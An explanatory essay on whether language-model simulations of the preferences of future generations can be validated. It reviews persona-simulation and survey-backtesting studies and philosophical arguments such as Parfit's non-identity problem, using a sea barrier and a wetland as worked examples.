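# Validating simulated preferences of people who do not yet exist

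## What is being simulated, and why it cannot be checked directly

A simulated preference is an answer that a language model gives when a user tells it to respond as a certain person or group, or to predict how they would respond. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are programs that learn from very large bodies of text to produce further text. Researchers and companies already use simulated preferences as a cheap substitute for surveys of living people. Some authors would also use them to represent future generations, who will live with the results of present decisions but have no say in them. A pollster can check a simulation of living voters by asking those voters, but nobody can check a simulation of future people this way because they do not exist yet.

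Suppose a coastal city convenes a citizens' assembly, in which residents hear experts, deliberate and make recommendations. Its topic is a proposed sea barrier designed to last 150 years. Today's residents would pay for most of the barrier, but people born in 2070 would live behind it and maintain it, and they might wish that an earlier generation had moved the city uphill instead. The organisers use a language model to represent these future residents in the assembly.

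They begin with a persona prompt, which describes the person the model should answer as, such as a 35-year-old nurse born in the city in 2070, with two children and a rented flat. They add background facts, such as projected sea levels, the barrier's upkeep costs and the city's expected population in 2105. They then ask the question, usually with a fixed list of answers. Because a model picks its words partly at random, they can learn little from a single run, so they run the prompt many times, or write several hundred personas that differ in age, income and occupation, and count the answers. The result looks like a poll, with perhaps 64% for the barrier and 36% for relocation, and comes with as many paragraphs of first-person reasoning as the assembly wants to read.

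No one born in 2070 contributed to this output. The organisers invented the persona, living experts made the forecasts, and the model learned from text that earlier people wrote. Persona prompts are sensitive even when they describe living people. In *Position: LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) warn that small changes of wording can shift the answers a great deal, and that naming a demographic group may push a model towards a stereotype of it. A persona born in 2070 is probably more prone to both problems, because almost everything about it except its birth year is a guess.

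### Proposals and trials

*Could AI Speak on Behalf of Future Humans?*, an essay by Scheuermann and Aristidou (2024), is an early statement of the idea. They use the term "AI Voice" for AI output that expresses the interests of parties who cannot speak in a decision, most clearly future generations and the natural environment. Their central distinction, between a right to voice and a right to decide, gives four possible roles. A facilitator has neither right and might only draw up an agenda that reserves time for absent parties' concerns. A consultant may advise but not decide. An optimizer decides without advising, for instance by dividing a conservation budget according to set criteria. A collaborator both speaks and votes.

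Some roles require more of the simulation than others. Casting a vote on behalf of people born in 2070 requires knowing what they will want, while setting aside an hour for their interests does not. Scheuermann and Aristidou recognize that decision rights raise hard ethical questions, and they ask for safeguards: participation by stakeholders and domain experts, openness about training data, and users who understand how AI works. Experts can catch a bad sea-level forecast, but the stakeholders cannot check their simulated preferences because they do not exist yet.

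*The Empty Chair* (Fulay and Roy, 2025) describes using a language model to represent absent stakeholders in a real meeting, a three-day assembly of 19 students on how their university should meet its climate goals, which included a zero-carbon campus by 2050. The idea came from an earlier student assembly whose members struggled to play their assigned characters convincingly. The tool transcribed the discussion live and passed the transcript to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which was told to invent three people whose perspectives were missing. Each persona had a name, an income, a profession, a political leaning and a life story, and at least one had to care little about sustainability. A second prompt produced each persona's reflections on what the students had said, and a third turned these into a question for a panel of experts. Four small groups used the tool for about half an hour.

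Fulay and Roy then asked the delegates about the tool. The delegates agreed most strongly that it sparked discussion of missing perspectives (a mean rating of 6.16). They rated its overall usefulness (5.61) and the questions it generated (5.42) lower, and some found the questions too general. Self-reported empathy towards people with other views on sustainability rose by 0.63 points, but the delegates had also taken part in other discussions that day and the study had no control group. Some groups took up questions from simulated small-business owners about the cost of green policies, but most of the generated questions never reached the panel.

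All of this measures how useful the personas were to the people in the room. A persona can start a good discussion and still get the views of real shopkeepers quite wrong. Fulay and Roy acknowledge as a limitation that they did not consult any of the people the personas were meant to represent. They could have done so, since those people were alive and mostly local. The prompt asked for other members of the university, people in the Boston area and outsiders affected by the university's policies. The personas that the paper describes are all contemporaries of the students, chiefly business owners and facilities staff, rather than members of a future generation.

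EU Policy Lab's *Many futures, many voices* (2026) describes a European Commission workshop in which participants questioned four AI-supported characters, presented as young EU citizens of 2040. The lab had based the characters on horizon scanning, a systematic search for early signs of social and technological change. Participants found some of the answers too specific and pointed out that it is hard to design policies for people whose values remain largely unknown. The lab offers the characters only as a stimulus for reflection. Their answers would also be easier to check than those in the sea barrier case, because most people who will be young adults in 2040 are already children, and somebody could interview them then.

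### How researchers check simulations of living people

When the simulated people exist, a researcher can score the simulation against their real answers, which serve as the ground truth. Fidelity is how closely the simulated answers match the answers that these people give or would give. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) reproduces an example from OpinionQA, a collection of survey questions. It asks what priority the American government should give to education spending in order to improve the quality of life of future generations. The ground truth is 53.8% for "a top priority", 34.0% for important but not top, 8.2% for a lower priority and 3.9% for not doing it at all. A model that returned roughly these shares would have high fidelity to living respondents on this question, but none of the answers come from the future generations that the question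 is about.

Matching the share of a population that gives each answer is a looser test than matching individuals, since errors about individuals can cancel out. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, tried to match individuals. An AI interviewer talked with 1,052 Americans for two hours each about their lives and opinions. For each person, the researchers put the full transcript into a model's prompt, told the model to imitate that person, and asked it 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes. The participants answered the same questions twice, two weeks apart.

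The simulations picked a participant's exact answer 68.85% of the time. When the participants answered a second time, they picked their own earlier answer 81.25% of the time. Most people quote the study's figure of 85%, which is the first number divided by the second and measures how accurate the simulations were relative to the participants' accuracy at repeating themselves.

A simulation's accuracy should be judged against how consistently people repeat their own answers, because survey answers are partly noise. People misread questions, change their minds, or hesitate between two options and choose one arbitrarily. No simulation can predict this noise, so a raw score of 69% may be good on questions where people's answers vary a lot and poor where they are steady. The retest shows how much there was to predict, but it is not a strict ceiling on accuracy. If someone chooses option A nine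 times in ten and option B otherwise, two of their sessions will agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), while a model that always answers A will agree with any one session 90% of the time. A model can therefore match a person's answers more often than the person does, just by knowing their usual answer.

In a similar study, *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions and built "digital twins" by giving a model each person's answers. The twins were 72% accurate on questions held back from them, which is 88% of the participants' retest accuracy of about 82%. The two studies' headline figures are less comparable than they look, because Toubia and colleagues gave partial credit for near misses on numerical scales, while Park and colleagues counted only exact matches on the survey.

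Both figures should also be compared with a baseline that involves no simulation. Park and colleagues supplied one in a 2026 revision of their study that used a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. Always choosing the most common answer to each question was right 59.3% of the time. Personas with only demographic details were right 60.4% of the time, those based on interviews 69.4%, and those based on interviews and survey answers 72.8%. Participants repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time, so relative to that consistency, always choosing the most common answer scores about 75%. The demographic personas also captured little about individuals. They agreed with a simulation that had no information about the person 75% of the time and with the actual person 61% of the time.

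*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports a harder test of the twins, run by a group that includes most of the Twin-2K-500 team. The group invited the same participants back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on topics from hiring algorithms to luxury goods, and gave the twins the same questions. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the full twins scored 0.748, personas with demographics alone 0.746, the model with no personal information 0.734, and random answers 0.629. The average correlation between twins and their humans was about 0.20, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, compared with about 0.15 for the demographic personas. The personal data therefore carried some information, but not much given 500 answers per person. The researchers could not have learned this from the 88% figure and needed new answers from the same people.

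The most favourable result concerns preferences in the ordinary sense. In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) showed Americans pairs of short life stories that varied in income, age at death, working conditions and much else, and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. They gave the same pairs to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 before any results were public, so it could not have learned the findings from its training text. Two randomly chosen people agreed on a pair 61% of the time, a correlation of 0.22. The model agreed with a person on roughly two pairs in three, a correlation of 0.33 to 0.36 depending on whether it reasoned first. People asked again four weeks later made the same choice 74% of the time.

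So the model predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. Part of the reason is the steadiness described above. Abdel Haq and colleagues estimate that people answered as if at random 30% of the time and the model less than 10%. The rest is that the model identified the majority's preference in an estimated 86 to 92% of pairs. Giving it a respondent's age, gender, family situation and attitudes did not meaningfully improve its predictions. GPT-5.4 was therefore predicting what a typical American of the mid-2020s wants from life, and it is far from obvious how to get from that to what a typical resident of a coastal city in 2105 would want.

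### What is missing for people not yet born

Each of these studies depended on data that people born in 2070 cannot supply. They have given no answers to score a simulation against, and no second set to show how consistent their answers are. Interviews and survey answers raised the simulations of Park and colleagues clearly above the trivial rule, and people born in 2070 have given neither. A future persona resembles the demographic personas in that study, except that its demographics are also guesses. Abdel Haq and colleagues suggest that models might reach populations that left written traces but cannot answer surveys, such as historical cohorts (groups of people born in the same span of years), whereas future cohorts have left no traces.

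Waiting does not help the assembly, because people born in 2070 could not report their views as adults until the late 2080s, long after the city will have poured the concrete or decided against it.

People who do not yet exist also cannot object in the meantime to how they are simulated. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a system in which an AI delegate deliberates for an absent living person, who can later inspect and correct what it said. In *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) argue that policymakers can legitimately simulate a population only if it participates, including in validation. They have living communities in mind, particularly marginalised ones, but read literally, their rule would forbid simulating the unborn for policy at all. Anyone who wants to make an exception needs another safeguard to replace participation. Luo, Arora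 and Guirado also observe that ordinary tests of predictive accuracy break down for policy simulations, because nobody can observe events that never took place.

When data are lacking, researchers usually check a model against human answers that do exist, then trust it where there are none. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, call this approach "validate-then-simulate" and note that some researchers would extend it to past or future attitudes. They argue that even under optimistic conditions it cannot rule out systematic bias in the model's answers. They prefer to correct the model statistically using a sample of human answers, but that sample must come from the population being simulated.

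Claims about the preferences of future people therefore rest on proxy evidence, which is evidence about something else, offered as a sign of fidelity when ground truth is missing. Researchers who use a proxy also need to argue why doing well on it should make fidelity more likely. Three proxies are most common. In a backtest, a model predicts the views of a later cohort as of some past date, and researchers score the predictions against the surveys that followed. Researchers can also compare a model's answers with those of living people who role-play members of a future generation, as participants do in Japan's exercises with imaginary future generations. Finally, they can test stability by checking whether different models, differently worded prompts and repeated runs produce the same answer.

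## What a claim about future people's preferences could be true of

Backtests, role-players and stability checks are all meant to show that a simulation is accurate, but a simulated answer can be accurate about one thing and wrong about another. Suppose the model in the sea barrier case returns 64% for the barrier. The organisers might mean that 64% of residents in 2105 will tell a pollster they support it. They might instead mean that 64% would say this if the sea had risen by 80 centimetres, that 64% would come to say it once they understood the engineering and the costs, or that the barrier is good for residents whatever they say. A different observation would count against each of these claims.

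### Four targets for one answer

Taken as a forecast, the 64% is a claim about how a future population will answer a survey. This is the easiest reading to check in principle, because someone could ask a random sample of the city's adults the same question in 2105. If 1,000 people answer and 41% favour the barrier, the forecast was wrong, because the sampling error for a sample of that size is only about three points either way. Researchers who use models to forecast answers to the General Social Survey make the same kind of claim over much shorter spans.

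The pollster does have to ask the same question, which may be difficult. Kevin Jae, an independent scholar who writes on future generations, argues that every generation describes its world with its own system of meanings. By 2105, "the barrier" might chiefly mean a seaside promenade or the emblem of a political party. The old wording would then measure something different, so the forecasters would need to specify in advance what counts as the same question.

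Most future personas come with a scenario, which makes the forecast conditional. The organisers now predict what residents would say if the sea had risen by 80 centimetres, the city had built the barrier and upkeep took a twentieth of its budget. The survey of 2105 can test this claim directly only if all of that happens. Otherwise the evidence has to come from elsewhere, perhaps from other coastal cities that did build. Even if the scenario comes true, much will also happen that the prompt left out, such as a war or a long recession, and the forecaster can blame any wrong prediction on it. The claim is therefore testable only to the extent that the forecaster has said in advance which unexpected events would excuse a wrong prediction.

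A researcher who distrusts quick answers may instead try to predict considered preferences, meaning what people would want after full information and reflection. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and Bakker, 2025) connects this aim with "extrapolated volition", a 2004 proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky to align AI with what people would value given better information, clearer reasoning and longer deliberation. Somebody in 2105 could partly check such a prediction by briefing a random sample of residents for a week, letting them argue, and polling them again. If support fell to 30%, that would be evidence against a simulation that had put considered support at 80%. It would not refute the simulation, because nobody has full information after a week, and a defender could always reply that a second week would have changed people's minds back. The result may also depend on the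 order of the briefings. If residents who hear about flood deaths first settle on a different view from those who hear about upkeep costs first, "what they would want on reflection" has no single answer unless the order is specified.

Finally, the organisers might be making a claim about welfare, meaning what is good for future residents regardless of what they say or would say. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, point out that false beliefs can lead people to prefer what is worse for them even when they care only about themselves, and conclude that welfare is not the satisfaction of preferences. Preferences may still be evidence of welfare. By contrast, the theories discussed in *A defence of informed preference satisfaction theories of welfare* hold that welfare consists in satisfying informed preferences. If those theories are right, considered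 preferences and welfare are the same target; otherwise, a claim about welfare needs its own standard. Records of drownings, illness and household income could show that the barrier failed to do what the simulation assumed. An opinion poll alone could not show this, and no observation can settle how much safety is worth a lifetime of higher taxes.

### Delegates and trustees

Political theorists distinguish delegates, who vote as their constituents would, from trustees, who vote for what they judge best for their constituents. Edmund Burke described his duty to the electors of Bristol in 1774 as that of a trustee. Fulay and colleagues observe that researchers nearly always score language models as delegates, by comparing their output with what people say, and they examine what changes when a model acts as a trustee.

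GPT-4o wrote biographies of 100 imaginary American voters, which were given to four models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Some of the policies were contested, such as raising the minimum wage, while others concerned five topics on which experts largely agree, including vaccination and water fluoridation. In the delegate condition, the model predicted the voter's choice. In one version of the trustee condition, it scored from 0 to 100 how well off the voter would be after a "yes" and after a "no" in each of six five-year periods. The scores for each option were added up, with each later period's score reduced by a constant discount factor, and the vote went to the option with the higher total. With a factor close to 1, the last five years count for nearly as much as the first five. A simpler version used one short-term and one long-term score and varied the weight between them.

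As a delegate, GPT-4o cast 65% of its votes for universal healthcare and 66% for more immigration. As a trustee that gave most weight to the long term, it cast 100% and 98%. On contested issues like these, the trustee votes generally moved towards the model's default, the answer it gave when the prompt described no voter. On topics where experts agree, they generally moved towards the experts' view. For example, GPT-4o mini, a smaller model, went from 53% to 100% in favour of allowing genetically modified food. Fulay and colleagues see a trade-off in which trustees do better on well-understood questions but bring more bias to the rest.

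The evidence for the better half of that trade-off is weaker than it looks. Every model's default already agreed with the experts on the five settled topics, so a move towards the experts was also a move towards the default, and the study's results cannot show which of the two attracted the votes. Tariffs fit neither explanation well. The expert consensus favours free trade, but Claude Sonnet's support for higher tariffs rose from 63% as a delegate to 99% as a trustee, while GPT-4o mini's fell from 64% to 3%. The two trustees had the same 100 voters and the same instructions, yet gave almost opposite answers about what was good for those voters. Because the voters were imaginary, it is impossible to check which trustee judged better by looking at how the voters' lives turned out.

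A simulated delegate for the residents of 2105 makes a forecast or a conditional claim about their preferences, and a survey could eventually show that it was wrong. A simulated trustee makes a claim about their welfare, over a much longer horizon than the 30 years in this study. Few questions about the next century have a settled expert answer, so the trustee's claims would probably reflect the model's present defaults.

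The philosophical case for representing future generations mostly concerns trustees. Zwarthoed (2018), in *Political Representation of Future Generations*, distinguishes two arguments for representation. The argument from justice treats it only as a means to a fair distribution between generations, which should be dropped if it does not work. According to the argument from democracy, everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a part in it. Both arguments are about interests, which Zwarthoed allows to include needs, opportunities and rights. Zwarthoed also cites the philosopher Anja Karnein's point that public deliberation exposes living citizens to many perspectives and so helps them imagine what the interests of future generations could be. None of this requires predicting the results of an opinion poll, so anyone who cites these arguments to support a persona that reports the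 opinions of 2105 has switched from interests to opinions.

### The argument that there is nothing to match

A sceptic may think that the discussion so far has conceded too much, because it assumes that there are preferences for a simulation to get right or wrong. The sceptical argument can be set out as follows:

Premise 1: A simulation can be accurate only if there is something for it to match.

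Premise 2: Nothing now fixes the preferences of people who do not exist.

Premise 3: Who will exist, and what they will want, depend on what we choose.

Conclusion: There is nothing for a simulation of future people to match.

The no-fact argument goes further than the common complaint that future preferences are hard to know. Jae makes that complaint, and argues that people who speak for the unborn tend to project the present onto them. One of Jae's examples is John Gibson, a member of the Canadian parliament who, in the 1947 debate on repealing the Chinese Immigration Act, invoked a duty to later generations to keep Canada white. If Gibson supposed that later Canadians would share this aim, later Canadians could contradict him. A charge of projection only makes sense if there are, or will be, real views that differ from the projected ones, so Jae's criticism is hard to reconcile with the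 no-fact argument.

Premise 1 seems right. One can value a persona for the discussion it starts, as the European Commission's workshop did, but this means giving up the claim that the persona is accurate, not defending that claim without a target.

Premise 2 is true if it means that no present fact settles how residents will answer in 2105. The conclusion follows only if it means that there will never be an answer, and the first claim does not imply the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* discusses a similar argument about rights. Richard De George argued in 1981 that future generations do not exist now and so cannot now be the bearers of anything, including rights. The encyclopedia's reply is that future people will have rights when they exist, that their interests then will determine those rights, and that our present actions can affect those interests.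 The same reply works for preferences. *A Preliminary Report on the Idea of Justice between Generations* (Huang 1997) quotes an essay in which Joel Feinberg similarly observed that the difficulty is less whether our descendants will ever exist than that we do not know who they will be.

Some philosophers, following Aristotle's example of a sea battle that may or may not happen tomorrow, hold that a statement about an undetermined future event is not yet true or false. If they are right, a forecast for 2105 can become accurate only in 2105. The survey can still score it then if anyone lives in the city.

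That delay matters a great deal in politics, even if it doesn't affect whether a claim is true. Setälä (2024) argues in *The Politics of Non-Existence* that nobody can validate whether claims made on behalf of future generations authentically represent their positions, which leaves room for biased and even opportunistic claims. Setälä is surely correct about the time of the decision. Nobody can hold the speaker to account then, but the speaker may still be right or wrong.

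#### Who will exist

Premise 3 contains two claims that need separate treatment. The claim about who will exist comes from Derek Parfit's work on the non-identity problem. In *The Non-Identity Problem*, part of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit argues that if your parents had not conceived you within a month of when they did, a different egg and sperm would have joined, and you would never have existed. A large public policy changes the details of daily life, and so changes who marries whom and when couples conceive. The share of people who owe their existence to the policy grows over time "like ripples in a pool", until, after one or two centuries, plausibly no one then living in the community would have been born under the alternative. Parfit asks how many of his readers could truly claim that they would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and cars. The Stanford Encyclopedia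 of Philosophy cites a recent European Commission finding that the Erasmus student exchange programme may have led to more than a million babies.

Parfit used this to raise a moral puzzle. In his Depletion case, a community uses up its resources, lives slightly better for two centuries, and leaves the people of many later centuries with a much lower quality of life. Those later people still have lives worth living, and they would not have existed if the community had conserved, so the choice is worse for none of them. Crespi (2011), in *What's Wrong With Dumping Radioactive Wastes in the Ocean?*, concludes that on conventional ethical premises we have no obligations to future generations. Parfit thinks that Depletion is still bad, and that the objection to it is just as strong as if the same people would have lived either way. Barry (1999), in *Sustainability and Intergenerational Justice*,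 notes that if an injustice must wrong assignable persons, nobody could ever behave unjustly towards future generations.

Forecasts do not depend on solving the moral puzzle, as another of Parfit's cases shows. Each year 2,000 children are born with a certain disability, and a government can afford one of two medical programmes. Under the first, doctors test and treat women during pregnancy, so that 1,000 children who would have had the disability are born without it. Under the second, doctors test women before conception and advise some to wait two months, so that 1,000 different children are born instead, without the disability. Either way, the number born with the disability falls to 1,000 a year. Parfit judges the two programmes equally worthwhile. The prediction of 1,000 cases is equally definite and checkable under both, although only the second programme changes who is born.

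Survey percentages are rates of the same kind. Support of 64% is a property of the city's population, and a pollster can estimate it from a random sample without knowing whether the same individuals would have been born under another policy. If different children grew up in the same streets, with the same schools and the same sea nearby, there would be no particular reason to expect the percentage to change.

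Non-identity does cause trouble for two more specific uses of future personas. The first is simulating individuals. Park and colleagues could compare each simulated person with a real one, but the 35-year-old nurse born in 2070 corresponds to nobody in particular. She can at most represent a type, and her first-person reasoning suggests more precision than a type has.

The other is regret. A persona might say it wishes the city had moved uphill in the 2020s. A real resident who said so would probably be wishing for a history in which they were never born. Parfit recalls a man who wrote angrily to *The Times* after a politician welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies. The man's mother had been 14 when he was born and his early years had been hard, but he was glad to be alive and was outraged by the suggestion that she should have waited. A pollster can ask residents of 2105 about the barrier,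 but everyone who answers will live in the history that followed from the decision, and many will owe it their existence. This may bias the count towards approval.

#### What they will want

Evidence also supports the other half of premise 3, that people's wants depend on what we choose. Mattauch and Hepburn (2016) review several examples in *Climate policy when preferences are endogenous*, where "endogenous" means influenced by the policy under study. People who move from a city with good public transport to one built around cars tend to own fewer cars there, apparently because they bring their old preferences with them. Mattauch and Hepburn acknowledge that it is unclear from the studies whether the streets and railways formed these habits directly or whether people picked them up from their neighbours. Food preferences and status symbols also change over time, and public policy can influence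 them. They argue that any choice about infrastructure, including leaving it as it is, will shape later preferences.

So this part of the premise is true, at least over decades, but the conclusion does not follow. A gardener's handbook can correctly list a plant's height as 20 centimetres if grown in shade and 50 if grown in sun, even though the gardener chooses where to grow it. Similarly, there can be one true answer about what residents of 2105 would say if the city builds the barrier and another if it moves uphill. The later survey will test only the answer for the option the city takes. There is also an unconditional fact about what residents will actually say, but an assembly could use a forecast of it only by first predicting its own decision.

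The argument therefore fails against forecasts and against conditional claims whose conditions are clearly stated. It has more force against claims about considered preferences, since reflection may have no single end point even for living people.

This objection is weakest against claims about welfare, because some needs hold in nearly every scenario. According to a teaching outline of Barry's essay, Barry accepted that we cannot imagine in detail what later people will consider a good life, but held that any such life will require adequate nutrition, clean drinking water, clothing, housing, health care and education. Beyleveld, Düwell and Spahn (2015) use a theory of human rights to give a related answer to both non-identity and uncertainty about future preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise holds that a right to subsistence does not require us to know who its holders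 will be. Under these replies, a simulation could be right about basic needs, but not much else. Residents of 2105 will need to stay dry, but this does not settle the choice between the barrier and the move uphill, since both are meant to keep them dry. It is also unclear why anyone would need a language model to identify such basic needs.

An older account makes future people's values matter more. In a 1972 paper that Huang summarises, the philosopher Martin Golding granted future generations presumptive rights. But he made the force of a person's claim on us depend on whether they belong to our moral community, an idea he paired with that of a social ideal. Hubin (1976), in *Justice and Future Generations*, objects that this leads to an odd and undesirable form of relativism. If membership depends on sharing an ideal, the more faithfully a simulation represented people with very different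 values, the weaker their claim on us would be. Barry's list of needs does not have this consequence.

### A wetland and two contented populations

Future preferences can thus be real, and a simulation could in principle match them. How useful a match would be to someone making a decision is a separate question, and a simple case shows the difficulty.

A town owns a wetland and must decide in 2030 whether to keep it or to drain it for housing and a landscaped park. Suppose that people mostly come to like the place they grow up in. If the town keeps the wetland, the adults of 2105 will have spent their childhoods among reeds and herons, and most will be glad of it. If the town drains it, they will live in the houses and walk in the park, and most will be glad of that. Suppose also that a model predicts both populations perfectly:

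| What the town does in 2030 | Adults in 2105 who say keeping is better | Adults in 2105 who say draining is better |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the wetland | 80% | 20% |
| Drains the wetland | 25% | 75% |

The council now asks the model what the residents of 2105 want. A large majority favours keeping the wetland if the persona's background mentions the reed beds, and draining it if the background mentions the park. If it mentions neither, the model has to fill in one world or the other, or some mixture, and the council may never learn which. A developer who wanted the land could get a favourable result without saying anything false, by describing the future in which the development had gone ahead.

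The model makes no mistake in this example. Whichever way the town decides, a survey in 2105 will match the corresponding row of the table to the percentage point, so a more accurate model would not help. The problem is using the result as a verdict on the town's decision. Mattauch and Hepburn make the general point that a policy that changes preferences also changes the standard for judging that policy. *Happiness, higher wants, and policy evaluation* (2026) raises the same concern about policies judged by self-reported happiness, since institutions may shape the aspirations against which people judge their lives.

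The difference between the two rows, 80% against 75%, supports keeping the wetland only if the council should choose whichever policy leaves more people satisfied with the decision. The forecasts do not establish that rule, and it is doubtful because it favors whichever policy produces the people who are easiest to please. According to the teaching outline's summary of his essay, Barry warned that people might learn to find satisfaction in wholly artificial landscapes, walking on astroturf among plastic trees while electronic birds sing overhead. He thought that something horrible would have happened to them if they did not miss the real thing.

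Nature and Health's *Technological Nature and Human Well-Being*, a University of Washington page on digital and other substitutes for nature, describes a milder counterpart to this example from actual research. It calls this "environmental generational amnesia", in which people don't recognise the loss of nature because they never experienced the healthier baseline. It also reports that contact with such substitutes is better for well-being than no nature at all, but measurably worse than contact with real nature. If something similar were true in the town, the residents of the drained wetland would be content but worse off, and a perfect delegate would report only that they were content.

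Considered preferences might not depend on the town's choice. If residents of both futures learned in detail what the other life was like, they might converge on one answer, but they might equally well not. *Endogenous preferences, environmental economics, and welfare* (2026) treats changing preferences as an especially hard problem for large-scale interventions. When a cafeteria moves the fruit to the front of the counter, a planner can ask whether choosing fruit or cake fits better with the rest of what a person values. Growing up beside a marsh or in a housing estate may change those other values too, which leaves the planner with nothing fixed to compare against.

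For some decisions, most future residents would prefer the same option whichever one the council chose. The wetland would be such a case if, after draining, 70% of residents said that the town should have kept the marsh, because the new houses flooded every other winter. Majorities in both futures would then favour keeping it, so an accurate simulation would tell the council something it could use. The council can find out which kind of case it faces only by running the simulation under every option and comparing the answers.

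Where the answers do change with the policy, the council needs a standard that does not come from the simulated preferences. Parfit's standard, for cases in which the same number of people will live either way, is that an outcome is worse if the people who live in it are worse off than those who would have lived in the other. The council could use this to compare two different populations, but somebody must first say what makes a life go well. Barry, in an earlier paper that Huang quotes, asked instead that the overall range of opportunities open to later generations should not shrink. The wetland has an advantage on that test, which the council can recognize without forecasting anyone's opinion, because a later generation can still drain a marsh but will find it very hard to restore one. But Barry allowed new opportunities to make up for lost ones, so the houses would also count, and the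 council would have to judge whether they were enough.

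## Testing models on the later views of past generations

Backtests rely on the fact that pollsters have already surveyed many people who were themselves once in the future.

### How a backtest works

The researcher first picks an as-of date, a past date after which the model is supposed to have no information, and a later survey for it to predict. The time between the two is the horizon. The items are survey questions worded the same at both dates. The researcher then decides what to show the model, usually each item's earlier results, and records the percentage it predicts. A common score is the mean absolute error, the average distance in percentage points between prediction and result.

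An average error of six points could be good or bad, depending on how much opinion moved. Researchers therefore compare it with a naive baseline, which assumes that opinion stays at its last observed value. Ghenis (2026) ran backtests on the General Social Survey in *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?* For example, the share of Americans who thought marijuana should be legal rose from 48% in 2010 to 68% in 2024. The model forecast 60%, an error of 8 points, while the naive baseline was off by 20. But the share who placed themselves on the liberal side of the political scale was 29% in both years, so the naive baseline was exactly right, while the model forecast 31%.

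The choice of items can therefore determine which method scores best. If a researcher picks only famous social changes, the naive baseline will do badly, and a forecaster that always guesses "somewhat more liberal" will appear skilled. A fairer test includes items on which views did not change, and a second baseline that extends each item's past trend.

### Cohort replacement

Three different tests are called backtests. In the first, the model fills a gap in an old survey, using the same respondents' answers to other questions. In the second, it forecasts the opinion of a whole population, most of whom were already alive at the as-of date. The third tests the model on people who were unborn or infants at the as-of date, and only this one resembles the task of the citizens' assembly.

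Success at forecasting a population does not guarantee success with its newest members, because public opinion changes in two ways. People change their minds, and newer cohorts replace older ones as the old die and the young reach adulthood. Suppose that in 2000 the adults of two towns fall into three cohorts of equal size, and that in each town 40% support some policy. By 2025 the oldest cohort has died and a new one has taken its place:

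| | Oldest cohort | Middle cohort | Youngest cohort | New cohort | All adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both towns, 2000 | 20% | 40% | 60% | not yet adult | 40% |
| Town A, 2025 | died | 40% | 60% | 80% | 60% |
| Town B, 2025 | died | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

The total change is one third of the sum of the surviving cohorts' changes, plus one third of the difference between the new cohort and the one it replaced. In town A nobody changed their mind, so replacement accounts for the whole rise of 20 points ((80 − 20) / 3). In town B replacement adds 13 points ((60 − 20) / 3), and the middle cohort's change adds the other 7. A model that forecasts 60% for all adults is right in both towns. If it also forecasts 60% for the new cohort, it is 20 points too low in town A, but a score for the whole population will not show this error.

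The horizon of a backtest determines how much of this it can detect. The youngest adults in a 2024 survey were about four years old in 2010, so a backtest from 2010 to 2024 includes nobody born after 2010. In the sea barrier case, by contrast, almost every resident of 2105 is still unborn.

### Filling gaps in old surveys

In *AI-Augmented Surveys*, Kim and Lee (2023) ran an early and very large gap-filling test, which they have since revised. The General Social Survey adds and drops questions over time. For instance, it asked about same-sex marriage regularly only from the 2000s, and it stopped asking about school busing in 1996. Kim and Lee wanted to estimate what Americans would have answered in the missing years, which they call retrodiction.

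Kim and Lee used the answers of 68,846 people to 3,699 questions between 1972 and 2021, reducing each answer to agree or disagree. A small language model, Alpaca-7B, turned the wording of each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A second network learned similar lists for each respondent and each survey year, and combined all three into a probability that the person would agree. To test the system, they removed the answers for about a tenth of the question-year pairs, trained it on the rest, and predicted the missing answers.

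The average error was 3.4 points when the missing year lay between years in which the survey had asked the question, 4.6 points when it came before all of them, and 4.9 points when it came after. Kim and Lee call the last case forecasting, but it is much easier than forecasting the future because the system had already trained on the same respondents' answers on other subjects that year. It could learn that people interviewed in 2018 had become more tolerant in general and apply this to the missing question. The system had the same advantage in their best-known example, where its estimate of support for busing in 2019 matched a Gallup poll from that year, 23 years after the survey had stopped asking about busing. The training data included other answers from Americans interviewed in 2018 and 2021.

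Information about the year contributed almost nothing. Kim and Lee measured how well the system ranked people who agreed above people who disagreed, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Scrambling the questions lowered the score from 0.857 to 0.509, scrambling the respondents lowered it to 0.720, and scrambling the years lowered it only to 0.849. The system therefore relied mainly on the question and the person's other answers, but a persona born in 2070 has given no answers.

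Simple methods also did well where there was enough history. Fitting a curve to each question's past results gave an average error of 3.0 points, against 3.8 for the language-model system over all questions. The system did better when the nearest data were three or more years away (4.7 points against 5.4), and it could handle questions the survey had asked only once, which can't be fitted with a curve. A no-change forecast also needs only one past result, but Kim and Lee did not use one as a benchmark.

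The system was much less accurate on questions it had never seen in any year. Its predictions came within five points of the real percentage 74% of the time in retrodiction, but only 17.5% of the time on unseen questions. An assembly's question about a sea barrier in 2105 would probably be unseen, since few surveys have asked about anything like it.

### Forecasting American opinion

Ghenis's study is closer to a real forecast, because the model is given only an item's earlier results. In the main test, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, an older OpenAI model, was given the results of 16 items up to 2010 and asked to predict those for 2024. Its mean error was 6.4 points, about 30% lower than the naive baseline's 9.2. However, 11 of the 14 years came before the model's training cutoff, so its training data may have described some of the changes.

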